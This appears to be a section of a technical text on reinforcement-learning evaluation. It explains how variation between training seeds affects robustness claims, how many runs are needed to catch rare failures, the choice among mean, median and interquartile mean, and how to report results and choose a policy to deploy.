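### Other evidence on seeds

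Researchers have known for years that reinforcement learning results depend on the seed. According to Packer and colleagues, the 2018 study *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, by Henderson and others, found that results on four simulated robot tasks could be quite sensitive to hyperparameters, initial weights and random seeds. That study and most later studies of seeds trained and tested policies in the same environment, so they measure the variation already present before a tester changes θ.

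In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly more seeds reduce uncertainty about the final score. Their benchmark has eight simulated tasks in which an agent earns reward while keeping a safety cost low. They trained eight algorithms on the easiest version of each task with 20 seeds, and calculated the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final score with different numbers of seeds. On average, half the width of the interval was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five.

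Part of this narrowing is built into the method. For any task, a standard t interval extends 9.0 standard deviations either side of the mean with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.5 with 20. The differences between tasks are more informative. With ten seeds, the figure was about 5 per cent on two of the navigation tasks and around 30 per cent on the three most variable tasks. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent occasionally fails to learn a useful policy on the hardest tasks. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A small spread over a few runs is therefore weak evidence that the method is reliable.

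Seeds also matter on physical robots. Cowling (2026, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*) trained a low-cost arm to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket. The policies learned from recorded demonstrations instead of reward, and every seed used the same recordings. In testing, the ball positions stayed within the range of the demonstrations, but the room was about half as bright as in the recordings, which was a mild shift.

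With 100 demonstrations, one seed of a method called Diffusion Policy succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in none. The second seed failed all ten attempts again when Cowling repeated the test. Both policies usually missed the ball on the first grasp, but only one tended to recover. With 50 demonstrations, four seeds of SmolVLA, a small pretrained model, succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of 10. All four started from the same pretrained weights, so their training differed only in data order and random noise. Some of the gap came from policies that never started moving the arm.

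For the two other methods, ACT and π0.5, Cowling couldn't distinguish the differences between seeds from chance. These methods may be more consistent, but ten attempts are too few to reveal small differences. Between two tests of the same trained policy, the score changed by two successes out of ten on average, so a score of 6 out of 10 could easily have been 4 or 8.

A test can also give a clear result for each run without giving reliable evidence about the training method. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, and tested whether its decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning. They counted how many decisions changed when they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, and how many changed when they cut the reasoning in half. If filler changes more decisions than the cut does, the content of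 the remaining half must have had some influence.

Mendi and Bent trained the model three times with a reward for correct decisions alone. The difference was positive in two runs and negative (−0.07) in the third, and it was statistically significant in all three. The significance tests compared conversations, so each result applies to only one trained model. A researcher who trained the model once would have had strong evidence for an effect of the reward that the next seed might reverse. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers should compare rewards across training runs instead of across test items. They tested the model within its training range, but the same reasoning applies to a test with unfamiliar values of θ.

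Some experimental designs make runs agree more closely. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset to reach goals in simulation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a chance difference early in training can lead one run to collect different experience from another, and the gap can grow, but this can't happen when the dataset is fixed. They also divided training into four phases. After the first phase, all seeds continued from the same saved policy and differed only in the order of the data and the choice of practice goals. Agreement between these seeds wouldn't show that complete runs from scratch agree.

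The same study found that some methods were far more sensitive to hyperparameters than others. On a maze task, 66 per cent of the settings for one method reached at least 90 per cent of its best success rate, compared with 3 per cent for two others. A new user who tunes one of the sensitive methods is more likely to end up with a much worse policy than the published one, even if seeds make little difference.

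### How many runs are enough

A tester can run a trained policy on thousands of episodes cheaply, but all of those episodes use the same policy. To learn about the training method, the tester needs more training runs. Suppose there are R runs with E test episodes each, that the runs' true expected returns have standard deviation s_run, and that episodes within a run have standard deviation s_ep. The standard error of the overall mean is then

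√( s_run²/R + s_ep²/(RE) ).

If the standard deviation is 10 between runs (s_run) and 50 between episodes within a run (s_ep), five runs of 100 episodes each give a mean with a standard error of 5. Increasing the test to 10,000 episodes per run reduces the standard error only to 4.5, because the differences between runs remain. Dividing the original 500 episodes among 20 runs instead reduces it to 3.2. A tester who treated the 500 episodes in the five-run test as independent would report a standard error of about 2.3, less than half the true figure.

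A small number of runs can also miss rare failures completely. If a fraction q of runs fail at some θ, the chance of seeing no failure in R independent runs is (1 − q)^R.

| Share of runs that fail | Chance that five runs show no failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |

If one training run in five fails, a paper with five runs has a one-in-three chance of reporting no failures. The formula behind the statistical certificates also applies to runs instead of episodes. If all five runs succeed, the upper bound on the share of runs that fail is 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With ten successes out of ten, the bound is 26 per cent.

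This count assumes that the tester can tell whether each run has failed. If a policy succeeds in about half its episodes, 100 episodes give a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from policies that always or never succeed. Ten attempts on a physical robot are often too few to do this.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Suppose ten runs are tested at a heavy load, and eight have a success rate of 90 per cent and two have a success rate of 0. The mean is 72 per cent, a score that no run achieved. The median and the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) are both 90 per cent, so neither shows that two of the ten runs failed completely.

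The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs, so it can hide failures unless they make up more than a quarter of the runs. Töpperwien and colleagues used five seeds and averaged the middle three, so a failed seed lowered the score no more than one that did slightly worse than the rest. Röder and colleagues averaged the middle half of ten runs on Ball-in-Cup and Walker, so two complete failures could have gone unnoticed.

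Averages that leave out the extreme scores are still useful, because with few runs a single unusual score can reverse a comparison. Suppose one method has returns of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68, and another has 50, 52, 54, 56 and 118. The second method has the higher mean, 66 against 64, but only because of one run that may not happen again. The average of its middle three returns is 54, against 64 for the first method. If a researcher wants to know which method will probably do better in the next run, the first is the safer choice. A large part of the case for using robust averages to compare algorithms is that a few lucky seeds can make a new method look like an improvement.

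A claim of robustness is mainly about the bad cases. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of the runs, which are the results that would count against the claim. The ordinary mean is better in this respect because every failure lowers it, but two failed runs can lower it as much as ten mediocre ones. A paper can reasonably use the interquartile mean to rank methods if it also reports how many runs failed.

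### What to report

The most useful figure is a plot with one return curve per run, all on the same grid of θ. Each curve should follow the same policy across the whole grid, because the best run at one value may be the worst at another. For example, of the three gains at the start of this section, 1.1 is the first to fail as the motor gets stronger, but it has the lowest cost when the motor is very weak, at θ = 0.1 (4.81, compared with 5.82 for a gain of 0.9). A plot of the mean with a shaded band would not show this change in ranking.

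Below the plot, the tester can report the share of training runs above a threshold at each θ. Anyone who needs a success rate of 80 per cent can then see how often a training run reaches it. As with the grid, the tester should fix the threshold before seeing the results.

A report of the mean should also include the worst run's score and the number of runs. The worst of 20 runs is usually worse than the worst of five from the same method, so training more policies tends to make a method look less robust by this measure. Comparing methods by their worst run therefore requires the same number of runs for each.

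A lower confidence bound on the pass rate accounts for the number of runs. If eight of ten runs pass at some θ, the observed share is 80 per cent, but the exact binomial lower bound is 49 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If all ten pass, the bound is 74 per cent. These bounds hold for one value of θ at a time. Covering 20 values jointly with the Bonferroni correction lowers the bound for ten out of ten from 74 to 55 per cent.

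The tester can avoid this loss by using failure points. If each policy fails once as θ increases and doesn't recover, the tester can find the failure point of every run and take the lowest. With ten runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of future runs will not fail before that point. This statement covers every θ up to that point and needs no correction for the size of the grid.

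Ten or twenty complete training runs may cost too much for a large policy. A developer who can afford only one run should limit any claim to the policy that run produces.

### Choosing a method or approving a policy

A company installing one trained policy only has to test that policy. Eight of the ten runs with a mean of 72 per cent succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the company can install one of those if it can identify one by testing.

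Large differences between runs can help a company that trains several policies and deploys only one. If one run in five fails and the company trains five, the chance that all of them fail is only 0.03 per cent. But the company needs a test that reveals the failures, and in-range scores may not be enough, as with the CartPole policies that scored perfectly in range. An out-of-range test works if the company knows roughly which values of θ to expect. A test with added noise helped Yin and colleagues choose a policy for their robot arm. After choosing, the company should test the policy again on new values of θ and new episodes.

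When a researcher recommends a training method, the failed runs are part of the result, because other people will train their own policies with it, often only once, and may be unable to test them outside the range. Failed runs also matter to a company that retrains its policy regularly. If one run in five produces a policy that fails with a heavy load, and the company installs a new policy each month without an out-of-range test, the chance of at least one bad policy within a year is 93 per cent.
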